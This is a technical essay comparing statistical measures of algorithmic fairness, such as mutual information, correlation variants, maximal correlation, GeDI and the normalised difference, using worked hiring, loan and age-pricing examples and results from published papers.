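Mutual information does not show which group is favored. If the employer had hired 40% of the general group and 60% of the protected group, the mutual information would still be 0.029 bits. It also does not reflect how much better one outcome is than another. If the protected borrowers paid 4.9% and 5.1% instead of 3% and 7%, the result would still be 1 bit, although the difference in cost would be trivial.

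With several groups, the divergences D(a) show which groups differ most from the whole, but not in which direction. In New York's "culture fit" example, the overall scoring rate is 50%. Hispanic applicants, who have the highest rate (64%), contribute 0.010 bits to the mutual information between ethnicity and scoring above the median, and white applicants, who have a low rate (37.5%), contribute almost the same amount, 0.011 bits.

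Weighting by group size also means that a very small group can have an extreme rate and hardly affect the weighted average. An experiment in *MIFair* may illustrate this. Monnier and colleagues compared their method with one that penalises the unweighted sum of the groups' departures from the overall favourable rate, using data with 20 groups defined by sex and race. At the strongest setting they report, their model had the lower mutual information (0.0045 against 0.0054) but the larger total departure (0.191 against 0.081). The evidence is thin, and the table contains at least one misprint, because another row pairs a mutual information of 0.32 with departures that total only 0.021, which is arithmetically impossible.

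The size of mutual information is also hard to judge. For small disparities, it grows roughly with the square of the gap in rates. Hiring rates of 55% and 45% give 0.007 bits, a quarter of the value for 60% and 40%, although the gap is half as large. A disparity that fails the four-fifths rule can therefore look negligible. This difficulty and the missing sign are part of why Žliobaitė advises against the measure.

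### Ways of normalising it

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so dividing it by an entropy gives a value between 0 and 1. Žliobaitė divides by √(H(A) H(Y)), the geometric mean of the two entropies, as does Holistic AI's software documentation page *Prejudice Remover Regularizer*. Monnier and colleagues suggest dividing by the entropy of the outcome. An analyst could also use the entropy of the attribute, or the smaller of the two.

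| Version | Hiring | Loans | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, in bits | 0.029 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| I / √(H(A) H(Y)) | 0.029 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| I / H(Y) | 0.029 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| I / H(A) | 0.029 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| I / smaller entropy | 0.029 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The versions agree on hiring because both entropies are 1 bit. They differ on the other two examples because in each, one variable determines the other but not the reverse. Age determines the rate, but a customer with a rate of 6% could be 30 or 50. A borrower's rate determines the group, but a member of the protected group could have a rate of 3% or 7%. The geometric mean reaches 1 only if each variable determines the other, so it understates the dependence in both cases. For a study of discrimination, I / H(Y) is the easiest to explain, because it is the share of the uncertainty about outcomes that the protected attribute removes. I / H(A) is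 better for measuring how much a decision or score reveals about a person's group.

All of these versions still depend on group size. Suppose the protected group makes up a tenth of the applicants and the hiring rates are still 60% and 40%. The mean difference stays at 0.20, but the mutual information falls from 0.029 to 0.011 bits, and I / H(Y) also falls.

Normalising makes results from different outcomes easier to compare. *MIFair* warns in a footnote that raw values for different fairness criteria have no common scale. In its experiments, however, it compares a raw value of 0.0037 for equal favourable rates with one of 0.0019 for equal accuracy, and concludes that the model is less biased by the second criterion.

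Dividing by entropy doesn't work for continuous variables, because their entropy depends on the unit and can be negative. If interest rates are spread evenly over half a percentage point, their entropy is log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit when measured in percentage points. In hundredths of a point, the same rates cover a range of 50, and the entropy is 5.6 bits. Mutual information itself doesn't change with the unit, but it has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a continuous outcome is an exact function of a continuous attribute.

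### A cap on every decision made from a score

Mutual information has one practical advantage over the other measures. A decision that depends only on a score can't carry more information about the group than the score does, a result called the data processing inequality. For example, a threshold merges many scores into "accept" and "reject", which can lose information about the group but can't add any. So a vendor who knows the mutual information between score and group has an upper limit on the mutual information between group and any decision a customer bases only on the score.

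Pinsker's inequality turns this limit into a limit on the mean difference. For a yes-or-no decision, it states that a group's divergence from the whole population, in nats, is at least twice the square of the gap between their favourable rates. Let w₀ and w₁ be the general and the protected group's shares of the population, and d the mean difference. The general group's rate then differs from the overall rate by w₁d and the protected group's by w₀d. Averaging over the two groups gives

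I ln 2 ≥ w₀ × 2(w₁d)² + w₁ × 2(w₀d)² = 2w₀w₁d²,

where the factor ln 2 converts bits to nats. Therefore

|d| ≤ √[I ln 2 / (2w₀w₁)].

With groups of equal size this becomes 2√[(I ln 2) / 2]. The table applies it to five pairs of hiring rates.

| Hiring rates | Mutual information, in bits | Actual mean difference | Cap from Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
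| 60% and 40% | 0.029 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.119 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.531 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.18 |

The cap is almost exact for small disparities. When the mutual information is above 0.72 bits, the cap exceeds 1 and is useless, since no gap can be larger than 1. For two groups of equal size, the cap guarantees a gap of at most 5 percentage points only if the score carries no more than 0.0018 bits of information about the group.

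The cap from mutual information applies to cutoffs and to other kinds of decision rule, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance gives the exact largest gap for single cutoffs only. In the loans example the distance is 0.5, but a rule that selected the borrowers who pay exactly 5% would select everyone in the general group and nobody in the protected group, a gap of 1.

The guarantee fails if the decision also uses something besides the score, such as an interview. It is weaker when one group is small. If the protected group is a tenth of the population, mutual information of 0.029 bits allows a gap of up to 0.33. The guarantee also doesn't extend to the impact ratio. If an employer hires 2% of the general group and nobody from an equally large protected group, the mutual information is 0.010 bits, a third of the figure in the hiring example, but the impact ratio is 0.

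Training penalties often don't provide the guarantee, because they measure something else. Monnier and colleagues estimate the distribution of outcomes in each group by averaging the model's predicted probabilities, so for a yes-or-no outcome the penalty is 0 whenever the groups' average scores are equal. It would be 0 in an example from Han and colleagues, where one group has scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 and everyone in the other has 0.5. Yet a threshold of 0.45 would accept a fifth of the first group and all of the second.

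Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, in *Model-based and actual independence*, distinguish model-based independence, which concerns the probabilities a model assigns, from actual independence, which concerns the decisions it produces. They suggest that an older classifier by Calders and Verwer got better results because it achieved actual independence. An auditor should therefore compute mutual information from the decisions, or from the full distribution of scores, not from average probabilities.

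### A bounded substitute

*Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (Vologdin, Tao and Gilad, 2026) objects that mutual information has no upper bound, which makes it hard to tell a low value from a high one. This is partly overstated, since the maximum is 1 bit for two groups and log₂ k bits for k groups. But the maximum varies between datasets, and continuous variables have none.

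Their other objection is that noise added to protect privacy can be larger than the mutual information itself when the attribute and the outcome are nearly independent, because the true value is then close to 0. Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to published statistics, and the noise must be large enough to hide the effect of any one record. For mutual information in a database of n records, that effect can be of the order of (log n)/n.

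Their substitute uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual shares and those expected under independence:

U = 2 × TVD², where TVD = ½ Σ |p(a, y) − p(a) p(y)|.

In the hiring example, each of the four combinations is 0.05 away from its expected share of 0.25, so TVD = 0.10 and U = 0.020. Mutual information is almost the same, at 0.0201 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, U never exceeds mutual information. In the loans example, U is 0.50 and mutual information is 0.69 nats. In the age example, U is 0.82 and mutual information is 1.05 nats. Like mutual information, U is 0 only when the attribute and the outcome are independent.

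Vologdin and colleagues give its range as 0 to 2, but this scale is hardly more natural. With two groups, TVD can't exceed 0.5, so U can't either. The loans example reaches this maximum, but a reader who expected a range up to 2 would think the value was moderate. Their advice to compute the measure for two variables that are probably independent, and use the result as a baseline, is more useful.

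The gain in privacy is useful only with a large database. Under a common privacy setting (ε = 1), the typical noise for one pair of variables is 16/n. For 10,000 records, the noise is 0.0016, which is small compared with a value of 0.020. For the 200 applicants in the hiring example, it would be 0.08, four times that value.

### What chance adds to counts

The values so far describe whole populations. In a sample, mutual information is almost never exactly 0, because chance makes the groups' rates differ a little and a difference in either direction increases it. The average size of this error follows from the likelihood-ratio statistic used in significance tests, which equals mutual information multiplied by 2N ln 2, where N is the number of people. This statistic is closely related to the chi-square statistic. In the hiring example, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 8.05 and the chi-square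 statistic is 8.0.

If k groups and m outcomes are independent, this statistic averages about (k − 1)(m − 1). Dividing by 2N ln 2 gives the amount that chance adds:

expected error ≈ (k − 1)(m − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With two groups, two outcomes and 200 people, the error is 0.004 bits, which is small compared with the 0.029 bits for the employer who hired 60% of one group and 40% of the other. With seven ethnic categories, two outcomes and the 168 people in New York's example, the error is 0.026 bits, so a perfectly even-handed tool would be expected to show nearly as much mutual information as that employer. Dividing the categories by sex as well makes 14 groups and raises the error to 0.056 bits. The formula becomes unreliable when groups have only a few members, as some do here.

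An analyst can subtract the expected error, although the result may then be slightly negative. The analyst can also shuffle the group labels many times, recompute the measure each time, and see how often the shuffled data give a value as high as the original.

The same weakness affects training, which usually processes the data in small batches. Monnier and colleagues recommend batches large enough to represent every group. They considered training a second neural network to estimate mutual information, but some estimators of this kind only approach the true value from below and can be unstable, so they used counts instead.

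### Bins and nearest neighbours for numeric data

Counting how often each value occurs with each outcome does not work for numeric attributes. Suppose 200 applicants all have different dates of birth and half of them get jobs. Each date of birth corresponds to one decision, so the calculated mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum, even if the employer ignored age. Žliobaitė's tick for numeric attributes applies to the formula, which assumes known probability densities, but an analyst has only a sample and must estimate them.

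The simplest way is to divide the attribute into bins, but this loses information because everyone in a bin counts as identical. In the age example, two bins with a cut at 40 give 0.17 bits, and three bins (under 40, exactly 40, over 40) give 0.72, compared with the true 1.52. More bins would recover more of the dependence, but in a sample each additional bin also raises the error from chance.

*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* reports simulations with 100 people in which estimates from binned data were on average 0.012 too high with two bins, 0.037 with three and 0.056 with four. These figures are for the paper's own distance measure, but small bins cause chance differences in mutual information too.

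Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins. Picture each person as a point on a graph of age against interest rate. For each person, the estimator finds the distance to the k-th nearest point, where k is a small number such as 3. It then counts how many people lie within that distance in age alone (n_A) and in rate alone (n_Y). If age and rate are unrelated, many people of a similar age will have quite different rates, so both counts will be large compared with k. If the two are closely related, people of similar age also have similar rates, and the counts will be small. A common version, in nats, is

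I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_Y + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Replacing ψ by the logarithm shows that each person contributes roughly ln [(k/N) / ((n_A/N)(n_Y/N))]. This is the same comparison as in the definition, between the share of people near a combination of values and the share expected under independence.

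*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* uses an estimator of this family from the scikit-learn library and tests its stability. The test covers predictions of income, with age as the protected attribute, and of crime rates in US communities, with the share of Black residents as the protected attribute. For three training methods, the researchers drew 1,000 samples with replacement from the test data (the bootstrap) and recomputed the estimate each time.

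| Training method | Income: average estimate | Income: standard deviation / average | Crime: average estimate | Crime: standard deviation / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.237 | 0.076 | 0.321 | 0.028 |
| Reg-GDP | 0.252 | 0.044 | 0.152 | 0.138 |
| FREM (the paper's own) | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.076 | 0.053 |

The standard deviation is between about 3% and 14% of the average, and the paper concludes that the estimator is stable. However, a stable estimate can be consistently wrong, so the bootstrap can't show how accurate the estimates are. The bootstrap draws with replacement, so a sample can contain several copies of the same person. A nearest-neighbour estimator treats those copies as people who match almost perfectly in both variables, which tends to raise the result. The paper's main results for the crime data give FREM a mutual information of 0.022, less than a third of its bootstrap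 average of 0.076. The two figures may come from different models, so duplicates may not explain the whole difference.

The same paper uses mutual information only to evaluate its finished models. It trains them with another measure because the estimator would be computationally difficult to use during training. *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* mentions faster approximations from 2020 for mixtures of numeric and categorical variables. An analyst can check any of these estimators by shuffling the ages at random. If the estimate is still well above 0, the original estimate contains an error of about that size.

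## Correlation, and protected attributes measured in numbers

Pearson's correlation coefficient is far easier to compute than mutual information, and it has a sign. It divides the covariance of the protected attribute A and the outcome Y by their standard deviations:

r = cov(A, Y) / (σ_A σ_Y)

To get the covariance, the analyst subtracts each variable's average, multiplies each person's two deviations and averages the products. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations removes the units, so r is the same whether a file records age in years or months. It lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 or −1 only if all the points lie exactly on a sloping line.

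Correlation suits a pair such as age and interest rate, because differences in both variables are meaningful and the analyst doesn't need to choose a cut-off. If a lender charged 4% at age 20 and half a percentage point more for each additional decade, the correlation r would be 1.

### Two groups: the mean difference rescaled

Correlation also works for two groups once the analyst gives them numbers, say 1 for the general group and 0 for the protected group. The covariance is then w₀w₁d, where d is the mean difference and w₀ and w₁ are the two groups' shares of the population. The standard deviation of the attribute is √(w₀w₁), so

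r = d √(w₀w₁) / σ_Y.

In the hiring example, d is 0.20 and √(w₀w₁) is 0.5. The standard deviation of the outcome is also 0.5, because half the applicants got jobs. So r = 0.20 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.20. Here r equals d only because group membership and hiring outcomes both split evenly. If the protected group made up a tenth of the applicants and the hiring rates stayed at 60% and 40%, d would still be 0.20 but r would fall to 0.12.

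For two yes-or-no variables, r² is the chi-square statistic divided by the number of people. With 200 applicants and an r² of 0.04, the chi-square statistic is 200 × 0.04 = 8.0, the same value as in the section on the impact ratio.

The slope of the best-fitting line uses the same covariance but divides it by the variance of the attribute alone:

b = cov(A, Y) / var(A)

With groups numbered 1 and 0, the slope equals d. With a numeric attribute, it is the change in the outcome per unit of the attribute. The lender who adds half a point per decade of age has a slope of 0.05 percentage points per year. If the lender added only a twentieth of a point per decade, the slope would fall to 0.005 but r would still be 1. A borrower would care about the slope. Conversely, if rates also varied with loan size, r would fall even though each year of age still added the same amount to the rate.

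Numbering unordered categories makes both measures meaningless. Suppose three equally large ethnic groups apply for jobs, and an employer hires 40% of group A, 40% of group B and 70% of group C. If the analyst numbers the groups 1, 2 and 3, r is 0.24 when C is 3, 0 when C is 2 and −0.24 when C is 1. Cramér's V and the correlation ratio avoid this problem because they need no numbering.

### A curve with a correlation of zero

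The lender in the age example charges 8%, 6%, 5%, 6% and 8% at ages 20 to 60. The average age is 40 and the average rate is 6.6%.

| Age | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age minus average | −20 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Rate minus average | 1.4 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Product | −28 | 6 | 0 | −6 | 28 |

The products add up to 0, so both the correlation and the slope are 0, although age determines the rate exactly through a curved relationship. If the analyst replaces age with the squared distance from age 40, the correlation rises to 0.996. *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard example, in which a variable spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a correlation of 0 with its own square.

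This also affects attempts to correct models. Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, predicted incomes in Montana with age as the protected attribute. Their method finds the direction in the data that best predicts age, removes it and repeats. They compared a version that removes only straight-line relationships with one that also removes curved ones. Beyond a certain point, the straight-line version kept losing accuracy without becoming fairer, even after 200 rounds, while the other version kept improving.

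### Rank correlation

The simplest repair replaces the values with their order. Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks. Kendall's compares people two at a time:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

C is the number of pairs in which the older person has the higher outcome, D is the number in which the older person has the lower outcome, and the denominator is the total number of pairs.

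Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients both equal 1 whenever the outcome rises with the attribute, however unevenly. If people at the five ages paid 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 18%, Pearson's coefficient would be 0.83 and both rank correlations would be 1. But rank correlations can miss a relationship that changes direction. In the age example, the outcome rises with age in four of the ten pairs of ages, falls in four and ties in two, so Kendall's τ is 0. Spearman's coefficient is also 0.

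Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, build a fairness score for rankings on Kendall's correlation. The score is 1 − |τ|, so 1 means no tendency for older people to rank higher or lower. They also prove that, for two groups, the score reaches 1 exactly when the AUC between the groups is 0.5:

|τ| = n₀n₁ |2 AUC − 1| / [n(n − 1)/2]

Pairs within a group tie on the attribute, so they don't count towards C or D, but they remain in the denominator. With two large groups of equal size, |τ| therefore can't exceed about 0.5. If the protected group is a tenth of the list, the fairness score is about 0.82 even when every member of that group ranks below everyone else. A user who set a minimum score of 0.8 would accept that ranking. The score is more reliable with a truly numeric attribute, where few pairs tie.

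### Distance correlation

Distance correlation, which Gábor Székely and colleagues introduced in 2007, asks whether people who are close in age also tend to have close outcomes. The calculation starts with the age gap between every two people, |a_i − a_j|. From each gap the analyst subtracts the average gap for person i and the average gap for person j, then adds back the overall average:

A_ij = |a_i − a_j| − ā_i − ā_j + ā

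The same steps for the outcome give Y_ij. If gaps in age and gaps in outcome are unrelated, the products of A_ij and Y_ij average out to 0. The measure is

dCor = √[ mean(A_ij Y_ij) / √(mean(A_ij²) × mean(Y_ij²)) ].

In the age example, the numerator is 3.2 and the two averages in the denominator are 121.6 and 1.13. The ratio is 0.27 and its square root is 0.52. Some authors report the ratio without the square root, so a published value needs a note identifying the version.

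Distance correlation is 0 only under independence, so it detects curved relationships as well as straight ones. High values are harder to interpret because it reaches 1 only for a straight line. Here it is 0.52, even though age completely determines the rate. It also has no sign. Liu and colleagues include distance covariance, its unscaled numerator, among the penalties they compare for training models.

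Ferrara and colleagues' method swaps neighbours in a ranking until Kendall's correlation between the ranking and the protected attribute is as close to 0 as possible. To check for dependence that this misses, they computed distance correlation and several other measures before and after the swaps. One of these was the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which resembles distance correlation but compares similarities that decrease with distance.

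| Ranking | Protected attribute | Spearman, before → after | Distance correlation | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US communities by violent crime | Poverty rate | 0.62 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.36 | 0.300 → 0.143 |
| Defendants by predicted risk | Age | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.131 → 0.042 |
| Law students by admission test | Undergraduate grades | 0.22 → 0.06 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.032 → 0.003 |
| German borrowers by loan amount | Age | 0.03 → 0.01 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.005 → 0.005 |

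Ferrara and colleagues conclude that some non-monotone dependence remains, meaning dependence that doesn't run steadily up or down. Comparing the columns supports this conclusion, because distance correlation in the first three datasets was slightly below Spearman's coefficient before the swaps and well above it afterwards. However, Spearman's coefficient did not reach 0, so part of the remaining dependence is still a steady trend by that measure.

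The German figures are mostly noise. Distance correlation can't be negative, so chance pushes it above 0. With 1,000 people and evenly spread values, the usual formula gives about 0.05 even if the variables are independent. The other three datasets are larger, and their remaining values of 0.10 to 0.36 are too high for chance to explain.

Ferrara and colleagues keep Kendall's correlation as their target because swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes it by a fixed, known amount. The effect of a swap on distance correlation depends on the whole ranking, which makes a strict limit much harder to enforce.

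### Maximal correlation

Maximal correlation goes further and lets both variables change shape freely before computing Pearson's coefficient:

HGR(A, Y) = max over f and g of corr(f(A), g(Y))

The initials stand for Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi. The transformed variables need only have a finite variance above 0. In the age example, f can map each age to the rate the lender charges at that age, while g leaves the rate unchanged. The transformed variables are then identical, so the maximal correlation is 1. In the loans example, where the general group pays 5% and the protected group pays 3% or 7%, g can be 1 for a rate of exactly 5% and 0 for any other rate. This matches the group perfectly, so the maximal correlation is again 1.

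| Measure | Hiring | Loans | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Spearman | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance correlation | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

The four agree on hiring because a variable with two values has no shape to change.

*Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui, 2019) proposed using maximal correlation to extend fairness measurement to numeric attributes. Like mutual information, it is 0 only when the two variables are independent, but it has a fixed upper limit of 1.

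Nobody has to search through functions when both variables have a limited number of values. Baharlouei, Nouiehed and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, use a result from 1975 by Hans Witsenhausen. The analyst makes a table with the entries

q(a, y) = p(a, y) / √(p(a) p(y))

and computes its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The largest is always 1, and the second largest is the maximal correlation. For the hiring example, the entries are 0.30/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.20/0.5 = 0.4:

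| | Hired | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General group | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Protected group | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The singular values of this table are 1 and 0.2.

If one of the variables is binary, Baharlouei and colleagues prove a shorter formula. Let γ be the smallest average squared error with which the other variable can predict the binary one, and p the share of people with the value 1. Then

HGR = √(1 − γ / [p(1 − p)]).

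The best prediction of hiring from group is each group's hiring rate, which has an average squared error of 0.24. The best prediction that ignores group has an error of 0.25, so HGR = √(1 − 0.24/0.25) = 0.20.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, add up several of the singular values after the first, because a single one can miss part of the dependence. The sum can exceed 1. In the age example, the second and third singular values are both 1, so the sum is 2. They also cite a result that, when dependence is weak, mutual information in nats is about half the sum of the squared singular values after the first. For hiring, that is ½ × 0.04 = 0.020 nats, which matches the value in the previous section.

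### Estimating it from a sample

As with mutual information, a sample doesn't contain enough people at each value of a numeric attribute to fill in the table. Choosing the best functions from the data then produces a high correlation even when the attribute and the decisions are unrelated. Suppose an employer ignores age and makes yes-or-no decisions about 200 applicants spread over 41 different ages. If the function can take any value at each age, the best one would have a correlation of about 0.45 with the decisions, more than twice the real disparity in the hiring example.

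Every practical estimate therefore restricts the functions in some way. Mary and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which replaces each data point with a smooth hill and adds up the hills to estimate how common each combination of values is. The combined heights at the points of a grid give a table like the one above. If the hills are too narrow, the estimate picks up random variation in the sample, and if they are too wide, it blurs real patterns. Grari and colleagues object that a standard shape and a rule-of-thumb width won't suit every dataset. Lee and colleagues object that the grid scales poorly as the number of protected attributes grows.

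To train a model, Mary and colleagues penalise the chi-square divergence, an upper bound, instead of maximal correlation. The divergence is the sum of the squared singular values after the first, so it is never smaller than the square of the maximal correlation. The two are close when dependence is weak, but for two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.9, the square is 0.81 and the divergence is 4.26. Grari and colleagues warn that such a loose bound can penalise useful models too heavily.

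The proposed alternative uses two neural networks, one to transform the attribute and the other to transform the model's prediction. After each step, the program rescales both outputs to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then adjusts the networks to raise the average product of the outputs, which is their correlation. Meanwhile, it trains the prediction model to keep that correlation low.

*Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (2025) replaces the networks with polynomials, so that the same data always give the same answer. It found that models trained with the neural estimate were often slightly less accurate, and it suggests that the neural estimate tends to be too high. A flexible network can push the estimate up by fitting noise in a sample, even though in theory a limited set of functions can only make the maximum too low. The paper acknowledges that the true correlation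 in its real datasets is unknown, so it can't show directly which estimate is closest.

### Generalized Disparate Impact

In *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023) list this overfitting as one of three problems with maximal correlation. They add that its remedies hide important choices in technical settings, such as the kernel width or the network layout, and that the neural version can give a different result each time it runs.

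Another possible problem is that maximal correlation reacts to any dependence, including a change in spread. Suppose older customers' rates vary more than younger customers' but have the same average. The reason might be innocent, such as older customers taking out a wider variety of loans. An analyst who cares only about averages can't use maximal correlation to separate a difference in averages from a difference in spread. This is a flaw only if the question is about averages rather than independence.

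They also object that maximal correlation, like Pearson's coefficient, ignores scale. The lender who adds half a point per decade and the lender who adds a twentieth of a point both get a correlation of 1.

Their alternative, the Generalized Disparate Impact indicator (GeDI), leaves the outcome untransformed and makes the analyst choose the functions of the attribute in advance:

GeDI = |cov(F, Y) / var(F)|, where F = α₁f₁(A) + … + α_k f_k(A)

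The functions f₁ to f_k might be age, age squared and age cubed. The weights α are those that make F, suitably scaled, fit the outcome best, and their absolute values must add up to 1. To compute GeDI, the analyst runs an ordinary regression of the outcome on the chosen functions and adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. If the only function is the attribute itself, GeDI is the absolute value of the regression slope, which for two groups numbered 0 and 1 equals the absolute mean difference.

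Fixing the functions means that anyone who applies them to the same data gets the same result, and the coefficients show what kind of curve produced it. A short list of functions also fits less noise. For the employer who ignored age, a curve with five terms would have a correlation of about 0.16 with the 200 decisions, compared with 0.45 for an unrestricted function. The analyst can also limit each coefficient separately, for example to let an insurer's prices rise with age only in a straight line.

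Whoever computes GeDI has to choose the functions, and a convenient choice can hide a disparity. In the age example, GeDI is 0 with age alone. Adding age squared detects the curve, but the size of the result depends on how the file records age. It is 0.58 if age is counted in years from birth and 0.007 if it is counted in years from 40, because the same curve has different coefficients on the two scales. A value of 0 means the same on either scale, so GeDI with several functions works better as a condition to satisfy than as a measure of how large a disparity is.

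A limit on this indicator can be hard to meet, even when models are trained to meet it. Giuliani and colleagues trained models on two benchmark datasets, with age and the share of Black residents as numeric attributes, using the first five powers of each. Without any constraint, the indicator for predictions on new data was about four times its value in the original data for age and about twice for the share of Black residents. They then required it to fall to 0.20 of the original value. Most of the models came close to this on the training data, but on new data the averages ranged from 0.51 to 1.13. Choosing the functions in advance makes the measure reproducible, but it doesn't guarantee that a model that meets the limit in training will also meet it in use.

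Other measures that compare averages don't need a list of functions. Generalized demographic parity, one of the measures that Störck and colleagues use, estimates the average outcome around each value of the attribute, then averages the distances between these estimates and the overall average. The result is 1.12 percentage points in the age example. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) trains a model to estimate the average prediction at each value, then measures how much that average varies. Both measures keep a meaningful scale and detect the curve in the age example, but like GeDI they give 0 for the loans example, where only the spread differs.

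The choice between these measures can change which model looks fairest. Störck and colleagues scored the same predictions of crime rates with several of them. Under strong penalties, two older methods did better than theirs on maximal correlation, but by much less on generalized demographic parity. Under weak penalties, one version of their method did slightly better, most clearly on generalized demographic parity.

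### Finding the groups in the data

A high maximal correlation between age and interest rate doesn't show whether the young, the old or the middle-aged pay more. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* argues that dependence measures therefore can't locate a disparity. This objection applies less to a slope, whose sign shows whether rates rise or fall with age, or to GeDI, whose coefficients describe a curve. The paper instead returns to comparing groups, but derives them from the data.

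Its method, FairGroups, divides the range of the attribute into many small intervals and tries every way of joining neighbouring intervals into K groups. It keeps the grouping with the largest value of

V = Σ p_k (rate_k − overall rate)²,

where p_k is the share of people in group k and rate_k is that group's favourable rate. For two groups this equals w₀w₁d². Dividing by the variance of the outcome gives r², so the best split into two groups is simply the cut-off with the strongest correlation between group and outcome. The weights discourage the method from picking out a tiny group with an extreme rate.

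In the age example, two groups aren't enough to show how average interest rates vary with age. Separating either the 20-year-olds or the 60-year-olds from everyone else accounts for 34% of the variance in rates. The best three groups are 20, 30 to 50, and 60, which account for 91% of the variance and show that the lender charges both the youngest and the oldest borrowers more. The user has to choose K, the number of groups, and a K of 2 would have shown the higher rates at only one end of the age range.

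The paper tests the method on a model that labels photographs of women as "attractive". This target is only an illustration, and the original labels are known to be biased. The protected attribute is skin tone, which a program measures as a colour. On 84,602 photographs, the usual six skin-tone groups, based on the Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology, gave V = 0.078, while six groups from FairGroups gave 0.092. With two dimensions of colour and four groups, the gap between the methods was larger, with V = 0.054 for the standard groups and 0.084 for FairGroups. In one region of the colour space, the standard groups showed almost no disparity, while FairGroups found people who were labelled "attractive" at a rate about 20 percentage points below the overall rate.

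A method that searches for the largest disparity will find one even in random data, so an analyst should choose the groups on one set of people and measure the disparity on another. The paper did a version of this by applying the groups from its first set of photographs to 26,906 photographs from a second source. V was 0.090, almost as high as the 0.093 for groups chosen on the second set. Because the same models labelled both sets, this shows that the pattern is a stable feature of those models and not an accident of the first set.

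The paper also used the groups to correct the model, adjusting the scores to make their distributions more alike across groups. This reduced the maximal correlation between the labels and skin tone from 0.126 to 0.095 with the Fitzpatrick groups and to 0.039 with the FairGroups ones. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point in both cases.

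## Why the measures disagree about the same decisions

Three employers each consider equal numbers of applicants from the general and the protected group. The first hires 60% of the general group and 40% of the protected group, as in the hiring example. The second has few vacancies and hires 6% and 4%. The third hires almost everyone, 96% and 94%.

| Measure | 60% and 40% | 6% and 4% | 96% and 94% |
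|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Correlation | 0.20 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.029 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Normalised difference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The mean difference is ten times as large at the employer with rates of 60% and 40% as at either of the other two, and the mutual information is almost 20 times as large. The gap is two percentage points at both of the other employers, but the one with few vacancies fails the four-fifths rule and the one that takes almost everyone passes. The normalised difference is the same at all three.

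The measures disagree partly because the last two columns swap hires and rejections. An employer that hires 96% and 94% rejects 4% and 6%, and only the impact ratio treats rejections differently from hires. The rest of the disagreement comes from the measures' different standards of comparison.

### The normalised difference

The normalised difference divides the mean difference by the largest gap possible. Let q be the overall favourable rate, and w₀ and w₁ the general and the protected group's shares of the applicants. The gap is largest when the employer fills the same number of jobs but considers protected applicants only after hiring every general applicant.

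- If there are fewer jobs than general applicants, the general group gets all of them. Its hiring rate is q/w₀, the protected group's is 0, and the gap is q/w₀.
- If there are more jobs than general applicants, everyone in the general group gets one. All the rejected applicants then belong to the protected group and make up (1 − q)/w₁ of it, which is also the gap.

The smaller of the two expressions is always the one that applies, so

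d_max = min(q/w₀, (1 − q)/w₁) and δ = d / d_max.

If two groups are the same size and the overall hiring rate is 50%, the largest possible difference between their hiring rates is 1. If the overall rate is 5% or 95%, the largest possible difference is 0.10, so a difference of 0.02 is a fifth of the maximum.

The limit can be severe when the groups differ in size. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants belong to the protected group and the employer hires 900 people. Even if it hires all 100 general applicants, it must also hire 800 of the 900 protected applicants, or 89%, so the mean difference can't exceed about 0.11.

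Žliobaitė gives −1 as the value for the greatest possible advantage to the protected group, but her formula produces that value only when the groups are the same size. If the employer in the example hired all 900 protected applicants and nobody else, the mean difference would be −1, and dividing it by 0.11 would give −9. A negative difference has to be divided by a different denominator, min(q/w₁, (1 − q)/w₀).

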